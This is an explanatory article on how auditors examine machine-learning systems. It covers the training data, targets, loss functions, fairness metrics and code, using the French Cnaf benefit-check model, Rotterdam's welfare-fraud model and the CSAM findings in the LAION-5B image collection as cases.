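# Technical audits of machine-learning systems: how training data, objectives, bias controls and code are examined

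## What a technical audit examines

A technical audit systematically checks a machine-learning system's data, objective, metrics, bias controls and code against a stated claim or standard. The auditor inspects or tests these parts instead of relying on the developer's description of them. Machine-learning systems learn how to judge which benefit claims look wrong, or which patients will fall ill, from past cases whose outcomes people have recorded, rather than following rules written in advance. Public agencies, hospitals, employers and online platforms use them to help decide whom to investigate, treat or interview, and what to show to whom.

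### From past records to a decision

France's national family-benefits fund, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), uses a machine-learning system small enough to follow from end to end. The system gives each recipient's file a risk score, which staff at local benefit offices use to choose files to check. According to a January 2026 Cnaf presentation, this is one of three routes to a check. Another starts from an inconsistency found in a file.

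In June 2025 the Cnaf told its ethics committee that it was training its new model on two samples of checked files, from 2022 and 2023, that were representative of all recipients. An auditor would test that claim early, because the fund was already choosing files to check with an older model, known as the 2018 model. If it had trained the new model on the files that the old one picked, the data would have covered mainly households already under suspicion. The auditor therefore asks how staff drew the samples, how many files of each kind the samples contain, and how those proportions compare with the recipient rolls. Leakage is harder to spot. It occurs when the training data include information that would not be available when the model is used, such as a field that the caseworker fills in only during the check. A model trained with that field performs very well in testing but fails in use.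 To find leakage, the auditor needs the individual records, with the date on which each field was filled in.

An auditor next examines the target, the recorded quantity that the model is trained to predict. The fund's target is whether a check found an overpayment of at least €600 that lasted at least six months. Both cut-offs are choices, as is the decision to count overpayments. Deputies of the Ecologist and Social group in the Assemblée nationale, the French lower house, objected in an amendment that officials present the model as an anti-fraud tool, although the great majority of overpayments come from honest mistakes. If the purpose is to detect fraud, an overpayment is only a proxy, a measurable substitute for something hard to measure. The target also leaves out underpayments, although in April 2026 the Cnaf described the model as an aid to paying people what they are due, including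 arrears owed to recipients who had received too little. A caseworker who opens a flagged file may well find an underpayment, since the checks cover as much of the file as possible, but the target does not steer the score towards such files. An auditor would want the written definition of the target, the reasons for the two cut-offs, and a batch of checked files to label again independently.

The model predicts the target from 17 variables, which describe the household, its income, its benefits and recent changes to the file. The deputies listed some traits that, in their account, expose people to checks: a dependent child of 19 or over, several changes of rent within a year, lone motherhood, receipt of the disabled adults' allowance. The allowance shows why deleting a protected trait from the inputs may settle little. A model with no field for disability but with a field for the disability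 allowance has much the same information. (The deputies were arguing for a ban on this kind of targeting, and an auditor would check their list against the code.)

Training also needs a loss function, a formula that scores the model's errors and that training reduces. The fund chose logistic regression, a standard and fairly transparent method. It multiplies each variable by a number, adds the results and a constant to get z, and converts z into a probability of overpayment, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The usual loss for one file is −ln(p) if the file did contain the overpayment and −ln(1 − p) if it did not. An overpaid file therefore has a loss of 0.11 if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the model gave it 0.1.

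That formula is symmetrical. Giving an overpaid file a probability of 0.1 adds the same loss as giving a correct file a probability of 0.9. The fund's accountants and a family facing an inspection may weigh those two errors differently. Developers can weight the loss to reflect this, so an auditor asks for the loss function used in the training code. Some systems, including chatbots, are trained partly to maximise a reward signal, which is a score for each output. The objective is what training optimises, either the target and loss function together or the reward signal. Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) says one of the main risks of public-sector models is that developers optimise particular numbers and neglect legal compliance, transparency and fairness.

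Training produces a set of parameters. In the French case the list is short, roughly one number per variable and a constant. Raising e to the power of a variable's number gives its odds ratio. If the number for "rent changed this year" were 0.7, a change of rent would roughly double the predicted odds of an overpayment, other things being equal. Anyone with the list and a household's data can calculate the score by hand. La Quadrature du Net (2026), a digital-rights association challenging the system in court, asked the fund in January 2026 for the 2018 model, which was in use at the time of the disputed decision. When the association filed its observations, it had received no reply and had not seen that model's variables or odds ratios, though the code of the new version was already public.

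Parameters can also fit chance patterns in the training data, which is called overfitting. Beckstrom, in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, warns that performance figures will most likely be inflated if developers test a model on the data they used to build it. The auditor asks for test data that was not used in training, and may rerun the training code to check whether it produces the same parameters.

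Someone has to set a threshold for the predicted probability, above which a file goes to a caseworker. An office that works down the list from the highest score and has staff for 200 checks a month has in effect set the threshold at the 200th-highest score. Austria's employment agency, the AMS, used predicted chances of finding work to sort job seekers into groups, which affected the support they were offered. AlgorithmWatch's *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* reports that Paola Lopez, a doctoral candidate in mathematics, found that the agency's thresholds rested on technical considerations unrelated to employment policy and could have been very different. The agency had released two of its 96 models. An auditor wants to see the recorded reasons for a threshold and the results recomputed at other settings.

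Auditors examine the deployed code last. This code fetches a household's current data, computes the 17 variables, applies the parameters and passes on the score. It can differ from what the developers tested. For example, a variable may count months differently in the live system, or an old version may still be running. *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023), written for the European Union's board of data-protection authorities, tells inspectors to look for a version history, the training parameters behind every version, and a digital signature over the whole package to guarantee its integrity. The data can change even if the code does not. A French reform now pre-fills the income declarations on which benefits depend, and a year on, according to the fund, recipients approve 96% of declarations without asking for a change. Some mistakes common in the 2022 and 2023 samples have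 presumably become rarer, and the fund built a second model to allow for this.

### Error rates and fairness measures

A metric is a number that people use to judge a trained model, and it may differ from the loss that training minimized. Between April and July 2025, the Cnaf compared its new model with the 2018 one and found that it did better on both the share of tested files that contained the target overpayment (generally called precision) and the average sum overpaid per tested file. Precision does not count the overpaid files that a model fails to flag, so auditors read it alongside other rates.

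Suppose that 100 of 1,000 files contain the overpayment, and that a model flags 150 files and is right about 60 of them.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of flagged files that are overpaid | 60 of 150 = 40% |
| Recall | share of overpaid files that the model flags | 60 of 100 = 60% |
| False-negative rate | share of overpaid files that the model misses | 40 of 100 = 40% |
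| False-positive rate | share of correct files that the model flags | 90 of 900 = 10% |

Precision depends heavily on how common the problem is. If recall stays at 60% and the false-positive rate at 10%, but only 20 of the 1,000 files are overpaid, the model flags 12 files correctly and 98 wrongly. Precision falls from 40% to 11%, even though the model has not changed. A precision figure that a developer quotes from a population where cases are common will not hold where they are rare.

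All four rates also change with the threshold, but the AUC (area under the curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If three overpaid files score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and two correct files score 0.5 and 0.2, the overpaid file scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The AUC is useful for comparing models, but it measures only how well they rank cases, so a model with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms at the threshold an office has chosen.

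Auditors look for unequal treatment by computing results separately for subgroups of the population. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) defines the demographic parity gap as the absolute difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|, where f(x) is the prediction and A marks the group. For yes-or-no decisions, the average is the share selected. If an employer's model selects 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 45 of 100 in another, the gap is 15 percentage points. The impact ratio, which is the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies wrote into their guidelines on employee selection in 1978, a ratio below 0.8, like this one, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

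The rule is a rule of thumb, and a single decision can change its result when groups are small. If each group had 20 people, with 12 selected from the first and 9 from the second, the ratio would again be 0.75, but one more selection in the second group would raise it to 0.83, above the threshold. The result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a benefits office inspects 60 of every 1,000 households in one group and 45 of every 1,000 in another, the ratio of the inspection rates is 0.75. The ratio of the rates of not being inspected, 94% and 95.5%, is 0.98. The gap is 1.5 percentage points in both cases. Neither the gap nor the ratio measures whether the decisions were correct, so auditors also compare false-positive and false-negative rates between subgroups. They use the same comparisons to test bias controls, which are steps that developers add to the data, the training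 or the decision rule to reduce unequal treatment.

### Audits, procedural reviews and in-house tests

People use the word "audit" loosely in this field. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* noted in 2022 that a law that uses the word may mean a company's self-assessment or a rigorous review by independent outsiders. *Auditing AI*, a 2026 MIT Press book by the Marquand House Collective, gives a broad definition, quoted by Diakopoulos (2026) in *Auditing AI Behavior*. It defines an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the "core claims, expectations, or standards" that attach to an AI system. Auditors need those claims or standards to interpret their measurements, because a precision of 40% is neither good nor bad until somebody has said what the model is supposed to achieve.

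In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), Danaé Metaxa defines an AI audit narrowly, as a way to probe a system without direct access to its internals, descended from 1960s studies that tested whether employers and lenders obeyed new civil rights laws. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) includes the system's development among the things an audit evaluates. Technical audits have this wider scope. They examine the data, the objective and the code wherever the auditor has access, though they may consist only of outside testing when nothing else is possible.

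An audit of the French fund's procedures would instead establish whether the ethics committee met, who approves changes to the model and where a recipient can complain. All of that could be in order even if the model's target was badly chosen. It is also a mistake to treat a test of one component as if it were enough to judge the risk from the whole system and the company around it, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls an "abstraction error".

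The NAO and its fellow public audit offices in Brazil, Finland, Germany, Norway and the Netherlands produced a catalogue that combines both kinds of question. It covers governance, data quality, model development, testing before release, change control and live operation. It is less clear how much expertise auditors need to use it. Beckstrom, chief data scientist at the Norwegian audit office's innovation lab, thinks that highly specialised knowledge is not always necessary, because much of the work resembles any project audit, such as checking whether there was a clear goal and whether anyone can maintain the model once the consultants leave. The NAO wants auditors who understand common programming languages and model implementations. The NAO has the better case on the technical items, because asking whether the project had a goal will not reveal leakage.

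An audit may use exactly the same measures as a developer's own evaluation, but a third party runs it. Brundage and colleagues reserve "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true and use "evaluation" for any measurement or analysis of a system. The audits they propose include both. They put a third party in charge because a company in a hurry to release a system has a conflict of interest when it judges whether the system is ready, and may press its safety staff to narrow a test or sign off early. They are writing about the largest AI developers, but a benefits fund with a launch date is presumably under a milder form of the same pressure. Diakopoulos prefers to call a product team's checks on its own product "evaluation" or "assurance", and the fund's tests of spring and summer 2025 belong in that category, however careful they were.

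Separate audit teams inside a company can be independent of the product team, but Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders rarely see their results. Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors hired by the organisation, under a contract that sets the scope, from regulators, journalists and non-profits that it does not hire.

### Levels of access

What auditors can establish depends on their access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the terms now in common use. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and observe its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also read the model's parameters, follow its internal computations and retrain it in part to see what changes. Grey-box access covers partial arrangements, such as seeing the probabilities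 behind an output. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, including training data, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests. Goyal and colleagues note that companies and auditors still dispute how much access is enough.

For the French model, black-box access would let an auditor enter an invented household, change one variable at a time and see how the score changes. White-box access would also show the parameters, which describe a logistic regression almost completely. A large neural network has billions of parameters, and reading them one by one would not explain how the model works, so auditors with white-box access run experiments on its internal workings.

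Access to the data alone also has limits. *Auditing AI*, an essay by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues that shares its title with the MIT Press book, gives the example of a hiring system: developers can train both a discriminatory and a non-discriminatory model from the same records, so an auditor can find out which one an employer is using only by testing the finished model. Those tests do not show how the model came to be that way. White-box access does not show this either, because the training records are not part of the model. An auditor with every parameter of the French system but without the case files could not tell whether caseworkers had recorded the overpayments of 2022 and 2023 correctly.

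## Data balance and quality: Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Until 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Journalists who audited the model had more material than outside auditors usually get: the trained model, the code that built it and a row of data for each person in the training set. They did not have the outcomes, so they could not tell which of those people had broken the rules. Lighthouse Reports, the newsroom that led the audit, and its partner WIRED published the results in March 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* explains the tests, and WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) tells the story.

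### How the journalists got the model

The team sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests to public bodies in at least eight European countries. Its request template, described in Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), covered everything from training data and source code to caseworkers' handbooks. The reporters seldom sent the whole template at once. They started with general questions to an agency's press office. If the agency seemed unwilling, they asked only for technical documents, because uncooperative agencies tended to stop replying once they realised that someone wanted to audit them.

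Rotterdam was the most open. It released the source code, the list of variables, its own performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. That was enough for a partial audit, which the newsroom described in Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*. But the file containing the trained model was missing, and without it nobody outside the city could calculate a score. The city argued that fraudsters could use the file to game the system. The journalists replied that most of the inputs were traits people can hardly change, above all age, which had the most influence. (The reply is weaker for some other inputs, such as how often a recipient had emailed the city.)

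The dispute lasted a year. The city agreed at one point to produce artificial data on which the team could train a similar model, and at another to let the team into its "basement" to run tests on an offline machine and take away only aggregate results, but it backed out both times. At an appeal hearing in September 2022, the chairwoman asked whether the city could send her the model as a PDF. Days later the city, facing possible court action, agreed to hand over the file, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). The team also credits its informal talks with officials.

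The city never agreed to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead, it sent a web file of histograms showing how the values of each variable were distributed. In the file's code, the reporters found the individual rows of data behind the charts. The city confirmed the mistake and asked them to delete the data, which contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes. After consulting privacy experts and media lawyers, the reporters decided to keep it until publication.

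Few auditors can count on such an accident. Ten years after Michigan launched its unemployment-fraud system, a lawyer for people caught up in its errors told Feathers, in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, that he still did not know whether he had seen the actual algorithm.

### Five hundred decision trees

The consulting firm Accenture built the first version of the model in 2017. The city took over development in 2018 and trained a new model every year. The one it released dates from 2020 and 2021. It runs 315 variables through 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is female, in which each answer determines the next question. After at most nine questions, the tree assigns the person a number.

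The training method, gradient boosting, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The model adds up the numbers that the 500 trees assign to a person and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked all recipients by score and typically investigated the top 1,000 to 1,500.

Unlike the French benefits model, the Rotterdam model has no short list of parameters that an auditor can read. A decision tree that splits on gender first may then use data about children to score women and data about language to score men, so being male can raise one person's score and lower another's. To find out how a variable affects scores, an auditor has to run the model on data for many people, which is why the journalists spent a year fighting to get the model file.

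### Who was in the training data

The city trained the model on 12,707 people it had already investigated. It had chosen some at random, some after anonymous tips, and others through checks on a whole category, such as all men in one postcode area. Once the model was running, the city also investigated people because of their high scores, so each year's model learned partly from cases that earlier models had selected.

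How people are chosen for investigation affects what the model learns. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED both illustrate this with a hypothetical example; the numbers here are added. Suppose that 21% of men and 21% of women break the rules. The city investigates men at random, but investigates women only after tips, half of which prove right. The records then show violations by 21% of the men investigated and 50% of the women, and a model trained on them will give women higher scores even though both groups break the rules at the same rate. An auditor can look for this bias if each record shows how the person was chosen. Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, declined to give details.

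The two percentages in the example come from Rotterdam, where about half the people in the training data had a recorded violation, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. A score of 0.5 therefore did not mean a 50% chance of a violation. If the training data differed from the population only in how common violations were, multiplying the odds by (0.21/0.79)/(0.50/0.50), or about 0.27, would correct the scores. A score of 0.5 would become a probability of 21%, and 0.6 would become 29%. This correction doesn't change the order of the list, so a group that ranks too high because of how the city chose its cases would still rank too high.

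The city planned to train a successor model only on people chosen at random over the previous five years, according to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023). This is a better remedy because it addresses selection bias at the source, though it leaves a smaller dataset.

Auditors also count the people in each subgroup and compare the counts with a reference population. People under 27 made up 6.93% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so a representative set of 12,707 people would have included about 880 of them, but Rotterdam's included 52. Yet age was the most important variable in the model, nearly three times as important as the next, and being young raised the score.

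WIRED says the sample of young people was so small that it was "effectively useless". That is fair for the under-27s themselves, but the general decline of scores with age could still reflect a real pattern among the other 12,655 people. If a tree splits at age 35, it gives a 22-year-old a number learned almost entirely from people aged 27 to 34. The 52 cases under 27 are too few to tell whether that number suits 22-year-olds.

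Fifty-two people are too few to estimate an error rate precisely. Suppose an auditor had the outcomes and found that the model was wrong about 13 of the 52, an error rate of 25%. The standard error of a rate p measured on n people is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.25 × 0.75/52) = 0.06. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 37%. With 880 people and the same error rate, the interval would run from 22% to 28%.

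| People measured | Observed error rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 25% | 8% to 42% |
| 52 | 25% | 13% to 37% |
| 290 | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| 880 | 25% | 22% to 28% |

The top row is included because a false-positive rate uses only the people who did nothing wrong, perhaps half of the 52. If the developers kept back a fifth of the data for testing, the test set would contain about ten young people, too few for this formula to be reliable. The formula also assumes a random sample, but tips and themed checks may have brought in many of the 52, which would add an error that intervals don't measure.

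### What "fraud" meant

The model's target was a yes-or-no fraud label that covered both deliberate cheating and honest mistakes. The city acknowledged that many violations came from a rule requiring recipients to immediately report small changes in their finances or living situation, through a process that many of them do not understand. In a letter to the city council, Gemeente Rotterdam (2023) insisted that the re-examinations for which it had used the algorithm were periodic conversations, not fraud investigations. If so, the model was predicting whose payments would turn out to be wrong, and its score should not have been labelled "fraud".

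The label also changed meaning over time. Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) reports that the city later relaxed its rules on money from friends and family, and stopped cutting benefits when adults share a home. Penalties fell from 2,400 in 2019 to 749 in 2021. Some conduct labelled "yes" in the older records would presumably no longer count as a violation.

Some labels may have been wrong. The same article describes Oran, a recipient whom the city investigated in 2018 over a monthly loan from a relative. He had documented the loan as asked, but the city still decided to withhold €6,000 from his benefits. He cleared his name in June 2021, after two appeals. Unless staff corrected the records of people who won on appeal, a model trained in the meantime would have learned from the original finding.

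An auditor can estimate how often the recorded labels are wrong by having a random sample relabelled. For example, two experienced caseworkers could each read the same 200 closed files and sort them into lawful cases, honest mistakes and deliberate fraud, without seeing the original result or each other's answers. The auditor would then compare their answers with the recorded labels, and with each other to test whether the categories are clear enough to apply consistently.

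Raw agreement exaggerates this consistency. Two people who each marked half the files as violations by tossing a coin would agree on about half of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for that by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance. If the caseworkers agree on 80% of the files and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. It is worth calculating separately for people with poor Dutch, whose paperwork may be the hardest to judge. The journalists could do none of this, since they had neither the labels nor the case files. (Nor does anyone have case files for the billions of captioned images in some web-scale datasets.)

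### Caseworkers' opinions and empty fields

Of the 315 variables, 54 recorded a caseworker's judgement, for example of someone's appearance or ability to convince others. Caseworkers could also add comments, and the system turned any comment into a 1 and an empty field into a 0. A comment that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as one saying the opposite. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the system would use their comments to calculate a risk score.

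Fields such as "attitude" recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment. Lighthouse Reports found that people with weak Dutch were less likely to have comments in these fields. For one test profile, a migrant worker, the missing comments raised the score slightly. The field for spoken language had codes for 265 languages, but about half the people had the code 0, and the city did not know what 0 meant. People with that code were over-represented among the high scores.

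Auditors look for patterns in missing data by tabulating empty fields and default codes against subgroup, office, year and label. A cruder check is to replace every value with a 1 if someone filled in the field and a 0 if nobody did, then train a simple model on only those 1s and 0s. If the model predicts the label better than chance, the gaps carry information about the outcome, and the cause may be harmless or may be leakage.

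### Stand-ins for ethnicity

The model had no variable for race, ethnicity or place of birth, but about 20 of its variables dealt with language. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that selecting people as high-risk by language is indirect discrimination by origin. Poor Dutch is probably a closer proxy for non-Western origin among welfare recipients than in the general population, because few Westerners who speak poor Dutch, such as some Americans, receive welfare. Nationally, people with a non-Western migration background make up 51% of those on municipal benefits, and people with a Western one make up 9%. Rotterdam refused to give its own figures.

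For the successor model, the city planned to calculate the correlation between each variable and each protected trait. It would drop any variable with a correlation of 0.3 or more and look more closely at those between 0.25 and 0.3. The welfare files did not record origin, so to test for ethnic bias, staff needed population register data on people's countries of origin, their parents' countries of birth and their past nationalities. The city wanted to keep this information out of the model. Only one data scientist was to see it, and the city would destroy it afterwards.

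Checking variables one by one also misses how closely they track migration background in combination. Suppose ten variables each have a correlation of 0.2 with migration background and no correlation with each other. All ten pass the city's test, but together they account for 10 × 0.2² = 40% of the variation in migration background, as much as a single variable with a correlation of 0.63. Real variables are correlated with each other, so the total would usually be lower, but the city's threshold does not limit it.

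A better check is to train a second model to predict the protected trait from all the other inputs, and to measure its AUC on people left out of the training. An AUC near 0.5 means that this model found almost no information about the trait in the inputs. An AUC of 0.9 means that the inputs reveal the trait nearly as well as a separate field for it would. Even then, the risk model may not be using that information, so the auditor still has to examine the risk scores.

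Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that Rotterdam could have identified the model's biases before using it, by examining its variables in light of Dutch welfare history. The list of variables includes language, children and past partners, and somebody should have asked why. But the list does not show the size or direction of any effect. Being single, for instance, had little influence on the score, while the length of a person's current or last relationship had a good deal.

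A commission convened by the non-profit Algorithm Audit reviewed 17 of the variables. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), the commission rejected postcode, gender, low literacy, number of children and assertiveness, among others. It accepted missed appointments, type of household and age. It judged whether each variable was a defensible reason to select someone, and deliberately left data quality aside. Age could therefore pass the review despite being poorly supported by the data, which included only 52 people under 27.

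### Changing one attribute at a time

With the model running, the journalists could compare groups in two ways. They first scored the training data unchanged and looked at who landed in the top 10%. This measures how unequally the model flags people but does not isolate the cause, because men and women also differ in age, language and much else. They then made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, changed nothing else, and scored both. Any difference between a person's two scores comes from the gender field.

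| Attribute | People as they are | Same people, attribute changed |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | average score about 0.01 higher than men's | almost 0.02 higher |
| Being a parent | 1.7 times the expected share of high scores | 1.09 times, with one child |
| Dutch requirement not met | almost twice as likely to be flagged | more than 1.5 times as likely |

For parents, most of the gap disappeared in the second test, so it came largely from other things in their files, such as past relationships. For women the gap grew, because something else in their records was lowering their scores and partly hiding the effect of gender. An auditor who compared only the group averages would have underestimated that effect. According to Lighthouse Reports, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. People were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged when all the language variables were set to poor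 Dutch as when they were all set to good Dutch. Changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559.

Some fields cannot be changed alone because they depend on others. For example, a person whose parent field is "true" cannot have zero children. The team found more than 130 such dependencies in the code and data, and changed the linked fields together. Some of the resulting records still described improbable people, such as someone over 60 with a young child, and the model's scores are unreliable for people unlike anyone in its training data. As a check, the team repeated its tests on artificial records with similar statistical patterns. Most results held, though in the plain comparison men were now slightly more likely than women to be flagged.

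The effects of different characteristics combine in the model, so the reporters also built profiles based on people they had met. WIRED starts with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who ranks 16,815th on a list of 30,000. People ranked above 27,000 risk investigation. Changing the person's gender to female adds 4,542 places. Two children add 2,134, a recent break-up after a long relationship 3,267, and trouble paying bills 1,959. Together, these changes raise the rank to 28,717, within the range that risks investigation.

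These figures are approximate because the team had no real ranking and simulated one from the average and spread of scores that the city supplied. The effect of each change also depends on the order of the changes and on the person. Pepita Ceelie, a 61-year-old recipient whom the city had investigated twice without finding anything wrong, entered her own details in a reconstruction of the system. Switching the gender field to female raised her score by about 0.1, roughly five times the average effect.

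The tests show that the gender, parenthood and language fields changed people's scores, but not whether the groups with higher scores broke the rules more often. Checking that requires the outcomes, which the city refused to release. Even with the outcomes, an auditor would have needed to separate out the randomly chosen cases before comparing error rates.

### Accuracy and the city's response

In the city's own evaluation, the model was 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. If accuracy here means the share of investigations that find a violation, and random selection finds one in 21% of cases, then 1,000 investigations guided by the model would find about 315 violations instead of 210. The other 685 people would go through an investigation that found no violation.

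The city also released the model's ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold; the AUC is the area under this curve. The curve ran only slightly above the diagonal line that random scoring would produce. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh if the model did find 50% more violations than random selection, though this would still be a poor result for a model that used 315 variables about people's private lives.

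In defense of the model, Gemeente Rotterdam (the city government) reports that investigations from 2018 to 2021 led to more terminated benefits and repayments when the model had chosen the person than when the choice was random or themed. The investigators did not know how a person had been selected, which makes the comparison more credible. The city's case for the successor was much weaker. It claimed that a model trained on randomly chosen cases is "by definition" more effective than random selection, which is wrong because a model may fail to learn anything useful even from good data. The city also set a very low standard for the new model, an improvement of at least 1% over random selection.

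Rotterdam's court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned the city in 2021. Its report, *gekleurde technologie*, found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms outperformed older methods. It also found that nobody could trace how staff had settled ethical questions about the welfare model, and that the low-literacy variable could act as a proxy and bias the results. The city accepted all six recommendations. That same year, Richard Moti, the alderman responsible, maintained that there was "no bias in both the input and output".

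The model's code contained a script to test whether people of a given gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among those with high scores. The city never ran it, but officials say they ran similar tests, found over-represented groups, and changed the selection of variables four times before suspending the model in 2021.

The journalists gave the city three weeks to respond to their findings. The city called them "pertinent, instructive and partly recognizable" and agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. It went back to choosing people at random and later abandoned the successor model because it could not rule out bias. Amsterdam later tried its own model.

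Rotterdam's official description of the old system, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, is still public in the Algorithm Register. According to the English version, a machine translation last changed in July 2024, the algorithm did not process information that could lead directly to discrimination, "such as nationality, age or health status". However, age is the most important variable in the model file that the city handed over.

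## Training data too large to read: the LAION-5B image collection

Rotterdam's training set had 12,707 rows, few enough for an auditor to read. LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned images, had more than 5.85 billion. A person looking at one image a second without stopping would need about 185 years to see them all. Auditors of data on this scale either use software to search for something specific or draw a sample to estimate how common something is, and researchers have done both with LAION's data.

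### Links and captions

LAION is a non-profit that makes open datasets and models for AI research. It built LAION-5B from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, by collecting the address of each image and its alt text, the description a page provides for people who cannot see the image. It then removed pairs that did not match, using CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits an image.

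The collection contains only links to images, as LAION (2023) stresses, so anyone training a model on it must download the images from the websites that host them. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, trained it on parts of the collection. Because web pages disappear, an auditor who follows the links later sees only part of what those developers downloaded.

### Searching for illegal images

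David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, began his audit in September 2023 after a tip. According to Fortune (2023), another researcher had seen keywords in image descriptions that suggested child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the first examples he checked produced no matches.

The law forbids auditors to go looking for such images, so they cannot check a sample by eye as they might with welfare files. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that the researchers viewed none of the material. They relied mainly on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from image files. Child-protection organisations keep databases of hashes of known images, so software can look for matches without anyone opening a picture.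 A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, but a perceptual hash stays similar when someone resizes or compresses the image, so it can also find altered copies.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined both kinds of hash with classifiers, which can flag images that are not in any database. The team did the perceptual matching through PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that, by Thiel's recollection, accepts five requests a second. Checking the whole collection at that rate would have taken 37 years, so the team started with the entries most likely to be illegal and widened the search from there. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view such images, checked the results where it could.

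The search found 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse, and outside reviewers confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. Some of the other 2,218 may also be abuse images, because reviewers could not always tell, for example, how old a person was.

The confirmed images make up about one entry in 5.8 million, so an auditor who found none in a random sample would have learned very little. The chance that a million randomly chosen entries include none of them is (1 − 1,008/5,850,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 84%.

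A targeted search also misses some illegal images. About 30% of the links that Thiel's team checked were already dead. If those links had led to illegal images as often as the live ones, the original total would have been about 1.43 times (1/0.7) what the team could find. Thiel expected illegal images to vanish faster than others, and his "gut feeling" was that the true total was two to five times what he had found. This guess is reasonable, since hash matching finds only catalogued images and classifiers make mistakes. The team scanned no other public dataset for the report.

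The search also could not measure how the images affected the models. According to Thiel's report, as quoted by 404 Media, a model can combine what it has learned separately about children and about sexual activity, but the illegal images "likely" still had some influence, particularly where the same image appeared repeatedly.

LAION had filtered its data before release, partly by using a model to recognise concepts such as being under age. Thiel objected that being under age is a legal category, which an image model has not learned. He thought LAION could have removed every known abuse image if it had worked with a child-safety organisation while assembling the collection.

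### The cleaned release

LAION withdrew the collection on 19 December 2023. It complained that it had learned of the findings from the press only a day before publication, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. The complaint has some merit, because security researchers normally warn the maintainer first. But 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders discussed the possibility of such material as early as 2021.

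If LAION had deleted only the links to illegal images, anyone could have compared the corrected version with the original to get a list of those images. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time to hide the illegal ones among them.

The cleaned collection, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024 with 5.5 billion pairs. LAION (2024) used 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, plus about 3,100 from Thiel, to find and remove 2,236 matching links. LAION calls this figure an upper bound on the number of suspected links in the original collection and says it refutes claims that there were many thousands.

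The figure is an upper bound only for images that someone had already catalogued. Even among those, LAION could have missed altered copies, because it compared exact hashes. According to LAION's breakdown, the two organisations' lists produced at most 1,147 of the matches, so at least 1,089 of the 2,236 links matched only Thiel's hashes. Without his audit, a clean-up with 16.2 million hashes would have left about half of the links in place. LAION says that more than half of the 2,236 links are probably dead. That limits what someone can download now, but a model trained in 2022 may have learned from the images while the links still worked.

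LAION conceded that current filters alone cannot keep child abuse images out of web-scale data, and recommended that other developers also obtain hash lists. Cleaning the dataset does not change models already trained on it. Thiel praised the new release but wanted those "tainted models" withdrawn, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway ML took down an older version of Stable Diffusion that same week.

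### Sampling for hateful captions

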